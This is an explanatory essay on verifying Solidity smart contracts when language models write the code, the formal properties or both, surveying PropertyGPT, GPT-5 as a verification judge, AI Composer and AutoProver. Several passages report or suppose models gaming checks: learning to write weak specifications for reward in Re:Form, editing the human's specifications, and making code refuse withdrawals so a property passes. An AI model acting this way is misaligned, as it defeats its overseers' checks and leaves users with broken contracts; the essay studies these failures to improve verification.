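A better property starts from what the customers want, which is that nobody's withdrawal reduces the value of the remaining shares. Write $a$ for the assets withdrawn, $s$ for the supply, $t$ for the total assets and $q$ for the shares burned. As long as some shares remain, the value of each must not fall:

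$$\frac{t - a}{s - q} \ge \frac{t}{s}$$

which simplifies to $q \cdot t \ge a \cdot s$. On the faulty vault this fails at once, since $0 \times 3$ is less than $1 \times 2$. Yet the property adds nothing to the mutation score, because `certoraMutate` ignores rules that fail on the original contract. The contests handle this better. Code4rena asked participants to put failing rules in a separate file and explain the problem, and the judges then decided whether the bug was real.

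On the repaired vault, this property alone would score lower than one that restates the new formula. It allows the vault to burn too many shares, so it misses a mutant that removes the division. A second property, $(q - 1) \cdot t < a \cdot s$, prevents the vault from burning more of the customer's shares than rounding requires. Together, the two properties allow only the correct value of $q$, so they would catch every mutant that burns a different number of shares. A specification can therefore be sensitive to changes and also match what people want, but the score measures only sensitivity.

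### Comparing with something other than the code

Two benchmarks for models that write verified code in other languages use stricter tests than mutation. VeriEquivBench, which uses Dafny, checks whether the code and its specification are equivalent. CLEVER uses Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference specification that the model has not seen. If $f(x)$ is the code's result for input $x$, $G(x, y)$ means that the generated specification allows the result $y$, and $R(x, y)$ means that the reference allows it, the two conditions are

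$$\text{VeriEquivBench:} \quad \forall x, y:\; G(x, y) \Leftrightarrow y = f(x)$$

$$\text{CLEVER:} \quad \forall x, y:\; G(x, y) \Leftrightarrow R(x, y)$$

The first test would reject the three properties that caught every mutant of the faulty vault, because they don't determine the customer's balance, while the code does. It would accept them if somebody added $b' = b$, which restates the bug. It would also accept the rule that restates the rounding formula, because in that case $G(x, y)$ is $y = f(x)$. Requiring equivalence with the code rules out omissions, but like mutation testing, it can't detect an error that appears in both the code and the specification.

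It would also be hard to apply to a whole Solidity contract, because it requires a full specification of every function. It would reject useful partial properties such as $q \cdot t \ge a \cdot s$, which deliberately allow more than one result. It is practical for a single calculation, where it may be worth doing to find cases the author forgot.

CLEVER's test doesn't have this weakness, provided that the reference is right and its author worked independently of the code. The idea transfers to CVL for small formulas. This rule calls no contract and compares the model's rounding with a reference that rounds up:

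```
rule sameRounding(uint256 a, uint256 s, uint256 t) {
    require t > 0;
    mathint generated = a * s / t;
    mathint reference = (a * s + t - 1) / t;
    assert generated == reference;
}
```

The Prover can refute it with $a = 1$, $s = 2$ and $t = 3$.

A reference is hard to get. A benchmark has one because somebody wrote it in advance for a problem with a known answer, but a new contract usually has none. If the same model writes the reference, it may well repeat the rounding mistake. Contracts that follow a public standard, such as ERC-20 for tokens, are the best candidates because one carefully reviewed reference could serve thousands of them. But a team with a trustworthy reference can verify its contract directly against that reference and doesn't need the model's specification. The comparison is more useful for testing models. If a model's properties for familiar tokens and vaults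 often differ from the references, nobody should rely on its properties for a contract that has no reference.

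## Experiments with properties written or judged by language models

Researchers have measured whether language models can reproduce properties that people wrote and judge whether a given property holds. They have paid much less attention to how many of a model's properties pass without checking anything. The conclusions we can draw about vacuous or weak properties from a result therefore depend on how the team tested the properties and whose idea of correctness it used.

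### Properties adapted from audit reports

In *PropertyGPT* (2024), Liu, Xue and colleagues used GPT-4 to adapt existing properties to new contracts. They examined 61 Certora reports but collected their 623 human-written properties from only 23 of the projects, because the code or original properties of the other 38 were unavailable.

For each function to be checked, the system looks for similar code in the collection and gives GPT-4 the matching properties as examples, one at a time. GPT-4 writes a new property in PSL, a language that the team built by extending Solidity. If the property doesn't compile, GPT-4 gets the error message and up to nine attempts to fix it. The system then ranks the properties that compile and sends the best ones to a prover, which the team also built, using the solver Z3, because Certora's prover was closed-source. Because the properties are in PSL, the results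 don't show how well GPT-4 writes CVL.

Repairs raised the share of properties that compile from 63 to 87 per cent. However, the repair prompt instructs GPT-4 to delete a line that uses a nonexistent variable if there is no way to reimplement it. This is risky because, although deleting an assumption makes a property harder to satisfy, deleting an assertion weakens it, possibly until it checks nothing.

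The team also noticed that some properties compiled without calling the function they were meant to test. It added an automatic check for this and prompted GPT-4 to insert the missing call. The paper describes no other test for vacuity, and a property whose call always reverts would pass this check.

The ranking doesn't measure strength either. It scores properties higher when their code, wording and summaries resemble those of the human example. The team fitted the weights in this score to predict how close a property would come to the one Certora's experts wrote, but the formula explains only about 13 per cent of the variation in that closeness ($R^2 = 0.13$).

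To evaluate the system, Liu and colleagues set aside 90 human-written properties from nine projects. Two authors judged by hand whether each generated property was equivalent to one of these, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4 reproduced 71 of the 90 properties. Averaged over the projects, recall (the share of human properties reproduced) was 80 per cent, and precision (the share of generated properties that matched a human one) was 64 per cent. Recall was 100 per cent in four projects but 10 per cent for OpenZeppelin, a library of standard contracts.

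The generated properties were therefore judged against those written by Certora's experts. That is a respectable standard, but it cannot assess generated properties that matched none of the experts'. In one project, all 16 of these were examined, and 11 were true of the contract. The paper concludes that such properties usefully add to the human ones. Some probably do, but truth alone does not show that a property is useful, because vacuous and tautological properties are also true.

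The prover would not have filtered out rules with contradictory assumptions, because it accepts a rule if the assertion holds in every state in which the rule can end. SMTChecker and Certora Prover also pass such rules. Liu and colleagues note that the assumptions may describe infeasible states but report no vacuity check. Their prover also leaves out executions that revert.

Better evidence about strength comes from tests on contracts with known faults, in which the system exposed 9 of 13 published vulnerabilities and 17 of 24 past attacks. It also led to 12 previously unknown bugs that the affected projects confirmed and fixed. A vacuous property can't fail, so at least some of GPT-4's properties were not vacuous.

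But a property can fail on a faulty contract without describing the fault. One of the new bugs was in a function that pays fees to a group of validators and lets each of them withdraw more than its share. Write $F$ for the fees collected, $W$ and $W'$ for the total withdrawn before and after the call, and $a$ for the amount. The paper credits the discovery to this postcondition:

$$F - W' = W - W - a$$

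As printed, the right side is $-a$. The function requires $a$ to be positive and never lets $W'$ exceed $F$, so the property fails for every withdrawal, even in a contract that limits each validator correctly. If the first $W$ on the right is a misprint for $F$, the property holds for the faulty code, because $W' = W + a$. The failure did draw attention to a function with a real bug, but neither version of the property mentions a validator's share, so neither can show whether a repair worked.

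Another successful rule sets a fixed value for every input, including the name of the entry to add and a list containing a single token. It found its bug because the function overwrites an existing entry whatever the name is. If the rule had passed, the proof would have covered only those values, as if the rule had a `require` fixing each input.

### Wrong verdicts from the provers

A property can also pass because the prover is wrong, and experiments with models need an estimate of how often that happens. In *Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools*, Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues (2024) compared SMTChecker and Certora Prover on 323 tasks, each a pair of a contract and a property, and worked out the right answers by hand. Certora Prover could express 263 of the tasks and wrongly passed 7. SMTChecker could express 170, and wrongly passed 2 with the solver Z3 and 7 with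 Eldarica.

Some of these errors came from the tools' models of Ethereum. One contract records its balance at deployment and then does nothing. Certora Prover verified that the balance never changes, but anyone can force ether into the contract by destroying another contract and naming this one as the recipient of its funds. SMTChecker made a similar error on a function protected against callbacks, apparently because its model rules out balance changes when that protection is present.

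The researchers also found natural-looking encodings that pass although the intended property is false. Suppose a function `bar` rejects a call if the same account made the previous one, and the author wants to prove that nobody can call `bar` twice in a row:

```solidity
function inv() public {
    bar();
    bar();
    assert(false);
}
```

SMTChecker passes this encoding because the second call always reverts, so the assertion is never reached. But both calls come from the same sender, so the encoding misses the case where two different accounts call `bar` one after the other. A vacuity check wouldn't help, because the author intends the assertion to be unreachable and the check would warn whether or not the encoding was right.

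One CVL example is meant to check that money can always leave a contract. Its rule uses `satisfy`, which requires only one execution in which a payment succeeds, so the rule passes even though the owner can freeze all payments. The intended property requires that a payment can succeed from every state. A model that translates "users can withdraw" into CVL could easily make this mistake.

The group that built the benchmark used Solidity 0.8.24 and version 6.3.1 of Certora's software, and expected later releases to fix some of the faults. Two of the later changes already described, SMTChecker's wider support for the insufficient-funds check and the Prover's new treatment of other contracts' storage, concern different problems. Certora Prover's false pass on the bank property, in which a withdrawal triggers a deposit by another account, comes from the same group's 2025 experiments, so missed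 callbacks were still causing wrong verdicts that year.

### GPT-5 as a judge of properties

In *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) had people write the properties and asked language models to judge whether they held. GPT-4 and GPT-5 received a contract and a property in ordinary language. They had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown", explain the answer, and give a counterexample if the property was false.

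The dataset has five contracts, from a small bank to a simplified lending system. The researchers wrote 9 to 17 versions of each, many with subtle bugs, and paired every version with every property for that contract, which gives 2,034 tasks. They tested the models on 667 of these. GPT-5 was right on 92 per cent and GPT-4 on 63 per cent.

The table compares the results with the 2024 benchmark. "Passes" are properties that the tool or model reported as true, and "violations" are those it reported as false or, in SMTChecker's case, possibly false. Each GPT-5 row covers only the tasks that the tool listed above it could express.

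| Experiment | Passes | Wrong passes | Violations | Wrong violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Certora Prover | 104 | 7 (7%) | 159 | 65 (41%) |
| 2024, SMTChecker with Z3 | 88 | 2 (2%) | 60 | 11 (18%) |
| 2024, SMTChecker with Eldarica | 95 | 7 (7%) | 70 | 16 (23%) |
| 2025, Certora Prover | 254 | 58 (23%) | 235 | 56 (24%) |
| 2025, GPT-5 on the same tasks | 262 | 24 (9%) | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| 2025, SMTChecker | 86 | 14 (16%) | 120 | 25 (21%) |
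| 2025, GPT-5 on the same tasks | 129 | 19 (15%) | 125 | 6 (5%) |

The two experiments used different tasks, so the increase in Certora Prover's wrong passes doesn't mean that the tool got worse. The 23 per cent figure is also not an estimate for ordinary contracts, because the researchers planted faults. In 2025, SMTChecker left 48 of its 254 tasks undecided. The published accuracy of 81 per cent excludes these tasks, and counting them as failures would lower it to 66 per cent.

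It is also unclear how many of the 58 wrong passes were due to errors in the Prover. When a true property failed to verify, the researchers followed normal practice and added assumptions to exclude impossible cases, or supplied extra invariants. But if they then ran the same rule on every version of a contract, an assumption that was harmless for one version could have hidden the bug in another. The paper reports no vacuity check, so its figures don't distinguish prover errors from vacuous or weak rules.

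The experiment partly tests the strength of the properties, because each one is checked against many versions of its contract. The correct answers show which faulty versions each property should reject, so the same data could be used to compute a mutation score for a specification. The researchers used these answers only to grade the judges. They based the answers on their own reading of each property and, for the violated properties of the two most complex contracts, backed them with executable attacks.

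They also graded the explanations behind 304 of GPT-5's answers. Of the 273 correct answers, 271 had explanations without logical errors, but only 247 had complete ones. When the model rightly called a property true, its explanation counted as incomplete if it left out an assumption the property needs. A model can thus reach the right verdict without stating everything that justifies it, which is worrying when the model has to write the assumptions down.

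### Rules that differ from their descriptions

Bartoletti and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the plain-language properties from two recent Certora reports, 25 for the Safe wallet and 47 for infiniFi, a system for interest-bearing deposits. Whenever GPT-5 disagreed with Certora Prover, they compared the plain-language property with its CVL rule.

In 12 cases the description didn't match the rule. Four of the Safe rules applied only to calls that complete, a condition missing from the descriptions. One infiniFi description had a strict inequality where the rule allowed equality, and two rules left out functions that the descriptions included. In each case GPT-5 had judged the description correctly, and its verdict matched Certora's once the researchers corrected the wording. Six further disagreements on Safe arose because Certora had verified a modified contract with delegate calls turned off,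 a change not mentioned in the report.

So at least one in six descriptions differed from its rule. The share may be higher, because the researchers concentrated on disagreements and could have missed a mismatch when both verdicts were the same. These rules, written by professionals and taken from published reports, weren't necessarily bad, since some of the missing assumptions are reasonable. But readers of the reports would have believed that Certora had proved more than it had.

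The same comparison would be useful for model-written rules. A model judges the description, the prover checks the CVL, and a person investigates when the results differ. This can expose an assumption that makes a rule weaker than its description. It won't help if the description is itself too weak, or if the model also misses the fault. GPT-5 missed three violations that Certora Prover had found, and it made arithmetic errors in four cases with numbers in scientific notation.

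### Witnesses for violations

A model's claim that a property is false is much easier to trust if it comes with a working attack. Bartoletti and Lipparini built Neuroforger to produce such attacks. A person writes the specification as a Solidity test with gaps for unknowns, such as an amount, a list of transactions or an attacking contract. GPT-5 tries to fill the gaps so that the test demonstrates a violation, and the testing tool Forge runs the result. If the run fails, GPT-5 receives the reason and tries again.

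The same approach can't certify a pass. One execution, which anyone can rerun, is enough to establish a violation, but a pass is a claim about every execution. Neuroforger therefore returns "true?" when GPT-5 finds no violation.

The researchers drew 110 tasks from 17 versions of the bank contract and 22 properties. The property was true in 57 tasks, and Neuroforger correctly reported no violation in all of them, which it does by answering "true?". Of the other 53, it produced a working attack for 48 and missed 4. The researchers excluded the remaining violation because it takes $2^{256} - 1$ calls, which makes it impractical to exploit. So 4 of the 61 "true?" answers were wrong, or about 7 per cent. Most answers came at the first attempt, and none needed more than two retries.

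The certificate depends on GPT-5 following the rules when it fills the gaps in the test. It could, for example, insert an extra contract call where only a number is allowed. The researchers checked by hand and found no violations. An automatic check would also have to restrict the Forge command that sets an account's balance. This command represents money arriving from outside, but it can set any balance, so a test could use it to empty the bank and appear to prove a loss that no real transaction could cause.

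A witness also shows only a violation of the property as written. If whoever wrote the property forgot a necessary assumption, the attack may violate it without harming anyone. Some properties have no such witness. For example, "in every state, users can get their money out" is false if there is a state from which no sequence of transactions lets users withdraw, and showing that again requires a claim about every sequence.

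The researchers wrote the specifications themselves and report no vacuity test. A vacuous property has no violation, so Neuroforger would return "true?" for it, as it would for a correct contract. A small change would let the method test for vacuity, because a single execution that reaches the assertion shows that the property isn't vacuous. For the bank, the researchers could delete the line that requires another user's credit to change and ask GPT-5 for any completed withdrawal that meets the other conditions. Such an execution would start from deployment, so it couldn't rely on an impossible starting state, as Certora's vacuity check can. But a failed search wouldn't prove the property vacuous, whereas a solver can show that no such execution exists.

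### Feedback and rewards

Several systems that generate Solidity use automatic feedback, though not from SMTChecker or Certora Prover. *SolAgent* (2026) describes a system that runs tests in Forge and scans the code with Slither, a tool that looks for known bug patterns. The system in *Guiding LLM-based Smart Contract Generation with Finite State Machine* (2025) returns compiler errors and Slither's warnings to the model until none are left. *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation* (2025) uses such signals to train a model. Half of the reward is for following security rules, and 30 per cent is for code that compiles.

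This feedback can't be vacuous in the way a prover's result can, but it can be just as incomplete. The vault with the missing line compiles, and its error isn't one of the usual patterns. Missing logic seems to be common. In *SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote 9,000 contracts from plain-language descriptions. Omitted logic was the most frequent problem among the 2,398 that scored lower, at 35.3 per cent. This figure is rough because the same model graded the contracts.

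*Validating Solidity Code Defects using Symbolic and Concrete Execution* (2025) uses templates with finished assertions for known types of defect. The model only adapts the surrounding test code to the contract, which keeps it from weakening the assertions. It could still set up a test that never reaches the dangerous case, and templates don't cover properties specific to one contract.

The clearest experiments on training with a prover's verdict use Dafny instead of Solidity. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model wrote specifications for code it was given and received a reward when the verifier confirmed that the code satisfied them. The model learned to get the reward by writing weak specifications that the code trivially satisfied. *Re:Form* then added another reward based on whether one specification logically implies another, which lets a verifier compare their strength.

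Rewarding stronger specifications addresses the observed weakness, but the code remains the standard of correctness. When the code is wrong, the reward could turn a weak specification into one that just restates the code.

In the first training run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), also on Dafny, the average reward at the final checkpoint reached 0.752 on the training tasks but had fallen to 0.539 on separate validation tasks. The paper warns that a higher reward can have several causes, including the model changing the verification problem in ways the anti-cheating checks miss.

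### Measuring a vacuity rate

None of these experiments gives a vacuity rate for Solidity properties written by a model. Most of the materials for measuring one already exist, because the 2025 dataset contains plain-language properties, several versions of each contract and the right answers. A model would translate each property into CVL, and into SMTChecker's notation where possible. The experimenters would run the result on a version of the contract for which the property is true. For every pass, they would replace the assertion with `assert(false)` and run the prover again. The vacuity rate would be

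$$V = \frac{\text{passes that remain after the replacement}}{\text{all passes}}$$

Dividing by all the properties written would be misleading, because a model whose properties often failed to compile would get a lower rate. Timeouts need a separate count, and if a property has several assertions, each needs to be replaced separately.

The experiment should compare at least two conditions. In one, the model writes each property once without seeing a verdict. In the other, it sees the prover's output and may revise the property until it passes. The second condition should produce more vacuous passes, because adding assumptions is an easy way to get a pass. Comparing the number of vacuous passes in each would show how much vacuity comes from revising properties to get a pass and how much from misunderstanding Solidity or CVL. Repeating the second condition on faulty versions of the contracts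 would be a harder test, because the correct result there is a failure.

The faulty versions would also measure weakness. If a property isn't vacuous but passes on a version that should violate it, either the property misses the fault or the prover has made a mistake. A concrete attack can show which is true. If the attack meets the property's assumptions and makes its assertion false, the prover was wrong. If no known attack on that version violates the property as written, its translation is probably too weak.

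The researchers' own CVL rules for the same properties would provide a human baseline, which is needed to tell whether a rate of 5 per cent is a problem with models or with CVL. About 400 passes would be enough to estimate a rate near 5 per cent to within roughly two percentage points if the properties were independent. Properties of the same contract aren't independent, because a model that misinterprets one function may write a dozen vacuous rules about it, so five contracts are too few. The dataset has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it, and a convincing experiment would need contracts written after those models were trained.

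## Systems in which a model writes the code, the properties or both

When a property fails, a team can correct the code, weaken the assertion or narrow the assumptions. Any of these can produce a pass, and the prover's verdict doesn't show which one did. If a language model handles the failure, it matters what the model is allowed to change. People can keep the specification fixed and let the model write the code, keep the code fixed and let the model write the properties, or leave both to the model.

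### Four ways to get a pass

Fixing the specification seems to leave only the honest repair. But the model can also make the code refuse the difficult cases. Adding `require(g)` at the start of a function changes the description of the code from $C$ to $C \wedge g$, and

$$(C \wedge g) \wedge A \wedge \neg P \;\Leftrightarrow\; C \wedge (A \wedge g) \wedge \neg P$$

The solver gets the same problem as if somebody had narrowed the assumptions. The difference is that the deployed contract really does refuse those calls. Suppose people have fixed property 4, which requires a withdrawal of $a$ to reduce the customer's balance by $a$, and a model writes this:

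```solidity
function withdraw(uint a) public {
    require(a == 0);
}
```

The only call that completes is `withdraw(0)`, which leaves the balance unchanged, so property 4 passes. Property 3 and the invariant that the vault's total equals the sum of its balances also pass. The vacuity check gives no warning because `withdraw(0)` reaches the end of each rule. Yet customers are as unable as thieves to withdraw any funds. A fixed specification therefore needs properties about which calls must succeed as well as what they do.

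The table shows which changes a model can make without anyone's permission:

| What people fix | Correct the code | Make the code refuse cases | Weaken the assertion | Narrow the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the specification | open | open | closed | closed |
| the code | closed | closed | open | open |
| neither | open | open | open | open |

When the model can't change the code, narrowing the assumptions is often right, because a rule may start from a state that the contract can't reach. But if the contract has a real bug, the model should leave the property failing and report the failure rather than narrow the assumptions or change the property.

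### AI Composer: code for a given specification

Certora released an open-source alpha of AI Composer in December 2025. The user supplies a CVL specification, a Solidity interface that lists the functions the contract must have, and a text document explaining the system. Certora describes a loop in which one of Anthropic's Claude models writes an implementation, the Prover checks it, and the model tries again. At the end, the tool prints the code with the model's commentary.

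The specification can change during the loop, because the tool may propose changes to it or request that a requirement be relaxed. The tool may also prompt the user for help. Certora calls the process semi-automatic and advises users to "babysit" it.

Such a request can be perfectly reasonable. Take the vault that gives its customers shares, and write $a$ for the assets withdrawn, $s$ for the share supply, $t$ for the total assets and $q$ for the shares burned. An author who forgets about rounding might require exact proportionality:

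$$q \cdot t = a \cdot s$$

With $a = 1$, $s = 2$ and $t = 3$, this becomes $3q = 2$, which no whole number $q$ satisfies. The model could write the contract to refuse every withdrawal that doesn't divide evenly, but that would stop many customers from withdrawing. It would do better to ask for a weaker requirement, and there are two obvious candidates: $q \cdot t \ge a \cdot s$, which makes the vault round up, and $q \cdot t \le a \cdot s$, which lets it round down and give money away. A person who sees only "allow for rounding" may well approve the wrong one, and the Prover would then verify the faulty contract.

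Users can also change the specification after a run and start another run from the code already generated. This is sensible, since people notice omissions once they see an implementation. But the final proof covers only the last version of the specification, so a reviewer should compare that version with the one people first approved.

The repository includes a separate "sanity analyzer", which draws on more of the Prover's documentation than AI Composer does. Certora doesn't mention this analyzer in its account of the main loop. New code can make an old rule vacuous, so teams that develop this way need to run sanity checks on the generated contract, even if they checked the rules on an earlier one. Certora calls AI Composer a research prototype and warns against putting its output into production without thorough testing and auditing.

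Even if nobody touches the specification, the loop accepts a contract because it passes. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of being correct, a 5 per cent chance of being faulty but passing, and a 65 per cent chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the loop ends with a faulty contract is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.30 + 0.05} = \frac{1}{7}$$

That is a big improvement on accepting the first attempt, which would be faulty 70 per cent of the time. But if the contract is harder, so that only 2 per cent of attempts are correct and the same 5 per cent are faulty but pass, the loop ends with a faulty contract five times in seven. These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent because the model sees why the last one failed. The example still shows why a pass is weaker evidence of a correct contract when the task is difficult for the model.

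In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) tried the same division of labour outside Solidity. He wrote the specifications for a small solver in Rocq, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and a model wrote nearly all the code and proofs. The solver's purpose was simple to state, but the main invariant took about 50 lines, and he forgot parts of it. This was considerably faster than writing the program and proofs by hand, but not faster than writing the program by hand without proofs.

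The model also altered Spiwack's specifications. Such edits are easy to overlook in a large set of changed proofs, so he recommends keeping the statements that matter separately. For CVL, that could be a file of approved rules that the model can read but not edit.

### AutoProver: properties for a given contract

AutoProver works in the opposite direction. Its users supply a finished Solidity project and a design document, and the system writes the CVL. Solana Compass' *Certora*, an entry in a directory of blockchain projects, dates the launch to July 2026. According to Certora's *Auto-Prove Pipeline*, several agents, meaning language models that can use tools, work through six phases:

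1. An agent reads the source code and identifies the system's components, contracts and outside actors.
2. A setup tool prepares the project for the Prover and classifies external contracts.
3. If there are external contracts that need them, the system writes summaries to use in place of their code.
4. The system writes invariants for the whole contract, such as the consistency of balances.
5. For each component, an agent formulates properties.
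6. For each component, an agent turns these properties into CVL, runs the Prover and revises the specifications that fail.

The last step is riskiest when the contract is faulty. If the design document states that withdrawals reduce the customer's balance, an agent can write property 4, and the Prover will find the vault's missing line. The agent then has to decide whether the contract or the rule is wrong. Certora's description doesn't explain how the agent decides, or when it stops revising and reports a bug.

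The invariants can spread a mistake to other rules, because later phases may use them as preconditions. Suppose an agent wants to prove that customers can always withdraw what they own:

```
rule canWithdraw(uint256 a) {
    env e;
    require e.msg.value == 0;
    require a <= balance(e.msg.sender);
    require paid() + a <= max_uint256;
    requireInvariant solvent();
    withdraw@withrevert(e, a);
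    assert !lastReverted;
}
```

This rule would reject the useless vault that allows only `withdraw(0)`. It is false for the vault with the missing line, where one customer can withdraw everybody's money and leave the rest unable to withdraw. It still passes there because `solvent` adds the assumption that the total covers every balance. The invariant fails, so a user can see the problem in the whole report, but not in the results for this component alone.

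AutoProver can also store results, including the invariants, and reuse them in later runs if the project, the contract's path and name, and the design document are the same. The description of the stored key mentions the design document's content but not the source code's. If the key does leave out the source code, AutoProver could reuse invariants that the Prover checked only on an older version of the contract. Turning reuse off after changing the code would prevent this.

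As they write, the agents consult about 30 articles from Certora on common mistakes in CVL, covering vacuity traps, misused summaries and the behaviour of ghost variables. The articles should reduce the number of vacuous rules, but they can't detect those that remain. AutoProver's published phases include neither a separate sanity check nor a step where a person approves the properties. The Prover settings that AutoProver generates may turn on sanity checks, and users can run the finished rules again with `--rule_sanity`.

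AutoProver makes review easier by saving the original wording of each property, a list of the rules that implement it and, for each component, the model's commentary. A reviewer can check the rules against the original wording. The commentary is less useful for this check because, if the model misinterpreted a property, the commentary will probably present that misinterpretation as correct.

According to the directory Solana Compass, AutoProver infers the developer's intentions from the code and the documentation. Only the documentation can contradict the code, so if it is sparse, the agents have little evidence of intent beyond what the contract already does and are likely to write properties that restate the code. The directory also mentions a comparison, published in August 2026, with hand-written specifications for the lending system Aave v4, but gives no results. A useful comparison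 would count the injected bugs that each specification catches.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system for another language that takes the same approach with even less human work. Its agents study existing code, write specifications and prove theorems about the code in Lean. On three projects they produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in drone autopilot software. The bugs are better evidence than the theorems, because the developers can confirm a bug without trusting the specification that exposed it.

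### Shared misreading

CryptoPotato's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert Says* reports Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's argument that developers can have AI write both the code and the proofs of its correctness. Delegating the proofs is fairly safe because a checker rejects wrong proofs, though it can't reject a wrong property. University slides by CHESS (2026) use "vibe proving" to mean accepting code because a checker proved the stated property.

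The danger is greatest when the code and the property come from one reading of the requirement. Suppose the owner of a vault writes, "No customer may withdraw more than 100 a day", and means any period of 24 hours. A model takes "day" to mean a calendar day and writes:

```solidity
mapping(address => mapping(uint => uint)) public taken;

function withdraw(uint a) public {
    uint day = block.timestamp / 1 days;
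    taken[msg.sender][day] += a;
    require(taken[msg.sender][day] <= 100);
    // (the rest of the withdrawal goes here)
}
```

It then writes an invariant that matches:

```
invariant dailyLimit(address u, uint256 day)
    taken(u, day) <= 100;
```

The invariant holds and looks like the requirement, but a customer can withdraw 100 at one minute to midnight and another 100 two minutes later. No sanity check can detect this, because the invariant depends on the code and could fail. Deleting the `require` makes it fail, so testing with that mutant doesn't reveal the problem either.

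An author who took "day" to mean 24 hours would write a rule that makes two withdrawals less than 24 hours apart and asserts that they total at most 100. The Prover would refute that rule with the two withdrawals around midnight. The failure would get somebody to ask what the owner meant by "day", but it wouldn't prove that the code is wrong, because the owner might have meant calendar days.

Having separate authors write the code and the properties makes a misread requirement less likely to pass verification. If one author misreads 10 per cent of requirements and writes both the code and the properties from the same reading, up to 10 per cent of the contracts can pass with the mistake. If two authors each misread 10 per cent independently, both are wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, and even then the mistake passes only if their misreadings are compatible. Using two conversations with the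 same model probably gives a rate somewhere between these, because the same ambiguity can mislead the model both times.

CHESS describes how Amazon's engineers check Cedar, a system that decides who may access what. They prove properties of an executable model, write the production code separately in Rust, and compare the two on millions of generated inputs. Any disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. The method depends on the two being written separately. A language model that translated its own Solidity contract into a reference version would probably use the calendar day there too.

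### A large collection in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own prover. Although it is not in Solidity, it is the largest collection discussed here for which agents wrote most of both the code and the properties. It includes encryption, secure connections and a messaging client. It has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements that the prover must establish. About a tenth of these obligations (5,039) belong to a hash map that a person wrote.

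The human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed specifications but wrote no code or proofs for the agents' modules. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand. Philipp calls this figure illustrative, since it comes from comparing roughly six hours of supervision with a junior developer's six weeks on a single encryption scheme.

The prover proved every obligation, but most of them concern errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access. The proofs don't show that the code computes the right result for any of the newer encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, or for the main communication protocols. Philipp gives two examples of defects that the proofs didn't catch.

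One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed its proofs and the official tests for the smallest size, but the tests for the larger sizes revealed the error. Philipp treats this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification looks closer to weak than wrong, because the agents proved only the absence of run-time errors for this module.

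The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. Both sides derive their keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The standard and the agent's code had:

$$\text{standard: } \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \mathit{id}) \qquad \text{agent: } \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \mathit{id})$$

The proofs did not cover the order. When the agent's code communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the opening exchange appeared to work because it depends only on $H$, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had tested its code only against another copy, both would have made the same swap and the test would have passed. Philipp raises the same concern about tests that an agent generates for its own code.

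A mutation test would probably have pointed to the line in SSH. Swapping $X$ and $H$ produces the correct code, which should pass all the same proofs. The mutant would therefore survive, showing that the specification does not fix their order.

### What each reward pays for

Philipp also found that an agent with weak checks may get around them instead of improving its work. The same incentives apply when a developer trains a model on the results. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes how models learn to write proofs in Lean by trial and error, and adds that for software, somebody must first specify how the program should behave. If the model also writes that specification, it controls part of what determines its reward.

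The values below compare three possible rewards on the vault, using the same deletion and `require(true)` mutants as before. The first reward is 1 if every property passes and 0 otherwise. The second also requires that Certora's basic sanity checks give no warning. The third is the mutation score, provided that every property passes without such a warning. "Three properties" refers to those about the total, the amount paid and withdrawals above the balance.

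| Submission | Proof alone | Proof and sanity checks | Proof, sanity checks and mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty vault, property 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| faulty vault, property 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| faulty vault, three properties | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| faulty vault, property 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| repaired vault, three properties | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| repaired vault, three properties and property 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

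If the reward depends only on a proof, the model has no reason to check anything, because the vacuous property 1 gets the full reward. Sanity checks rule out property 1, but the model gains nothing by going beyond property 3. The mutation score rewards broader coverage, but with the same three properties, the faulty vault gets a higher reward than the repaired one, because leaving out a line also removes the mutant that would reveal the gap. To get the full reward for the correct vault, the model must write one more line of code and one more property.

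Property 4 on the faulty vault is the only submission that reveals the bug, and it receives nothing under any of the rewards. This is a serious defect in the rewards for a model that writes properties for fixed code, because finding bugs is much of its job. One remedy is to reward a failing property when somebody can confirm it with a working attack, like those that Bartoletti and Lipparini generate.

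Partial credit can make the problem worse. If the reward is the share of properties that pass, the faulty vault with properties 3 and 4 scores one half. Adding eight tautologies raises the score to nine tenths.

This comparison rests on definitions rather than training results. In the Dafny experiment in *Re:Form*, a model learned to write weak specifications when the reward was the verifier's approval. This supports the point about rewarding proof alone, but it doesn't show how often a model would find the weaknesses of the other two rewards.

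A developer could close part of the gap by scoring the model's properties on a correct contract that the model hasn't seen, and its code against hidden properties. On the repaired vault, the three properties would score two thirds regardless of the code the model submitted. But somebody who knows what the owner wanted has to write the hidden contract and properties.

### Who should own the specification?

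Certora argues for verified generation on the grounds that checks work better during development than after it. Leybovich argues in *Certora Launches the First Safe AI Coding Platform for Smart Contracts* that developers can explore designs with confidence if a prover continuously checks their security invariants. Certora co-founder Mooly Sagiv hopes for development that is "trustworthy by default". Certora's *The Next Chapter of Software Security* also argues that AutoProver could open formal verification to every developer.

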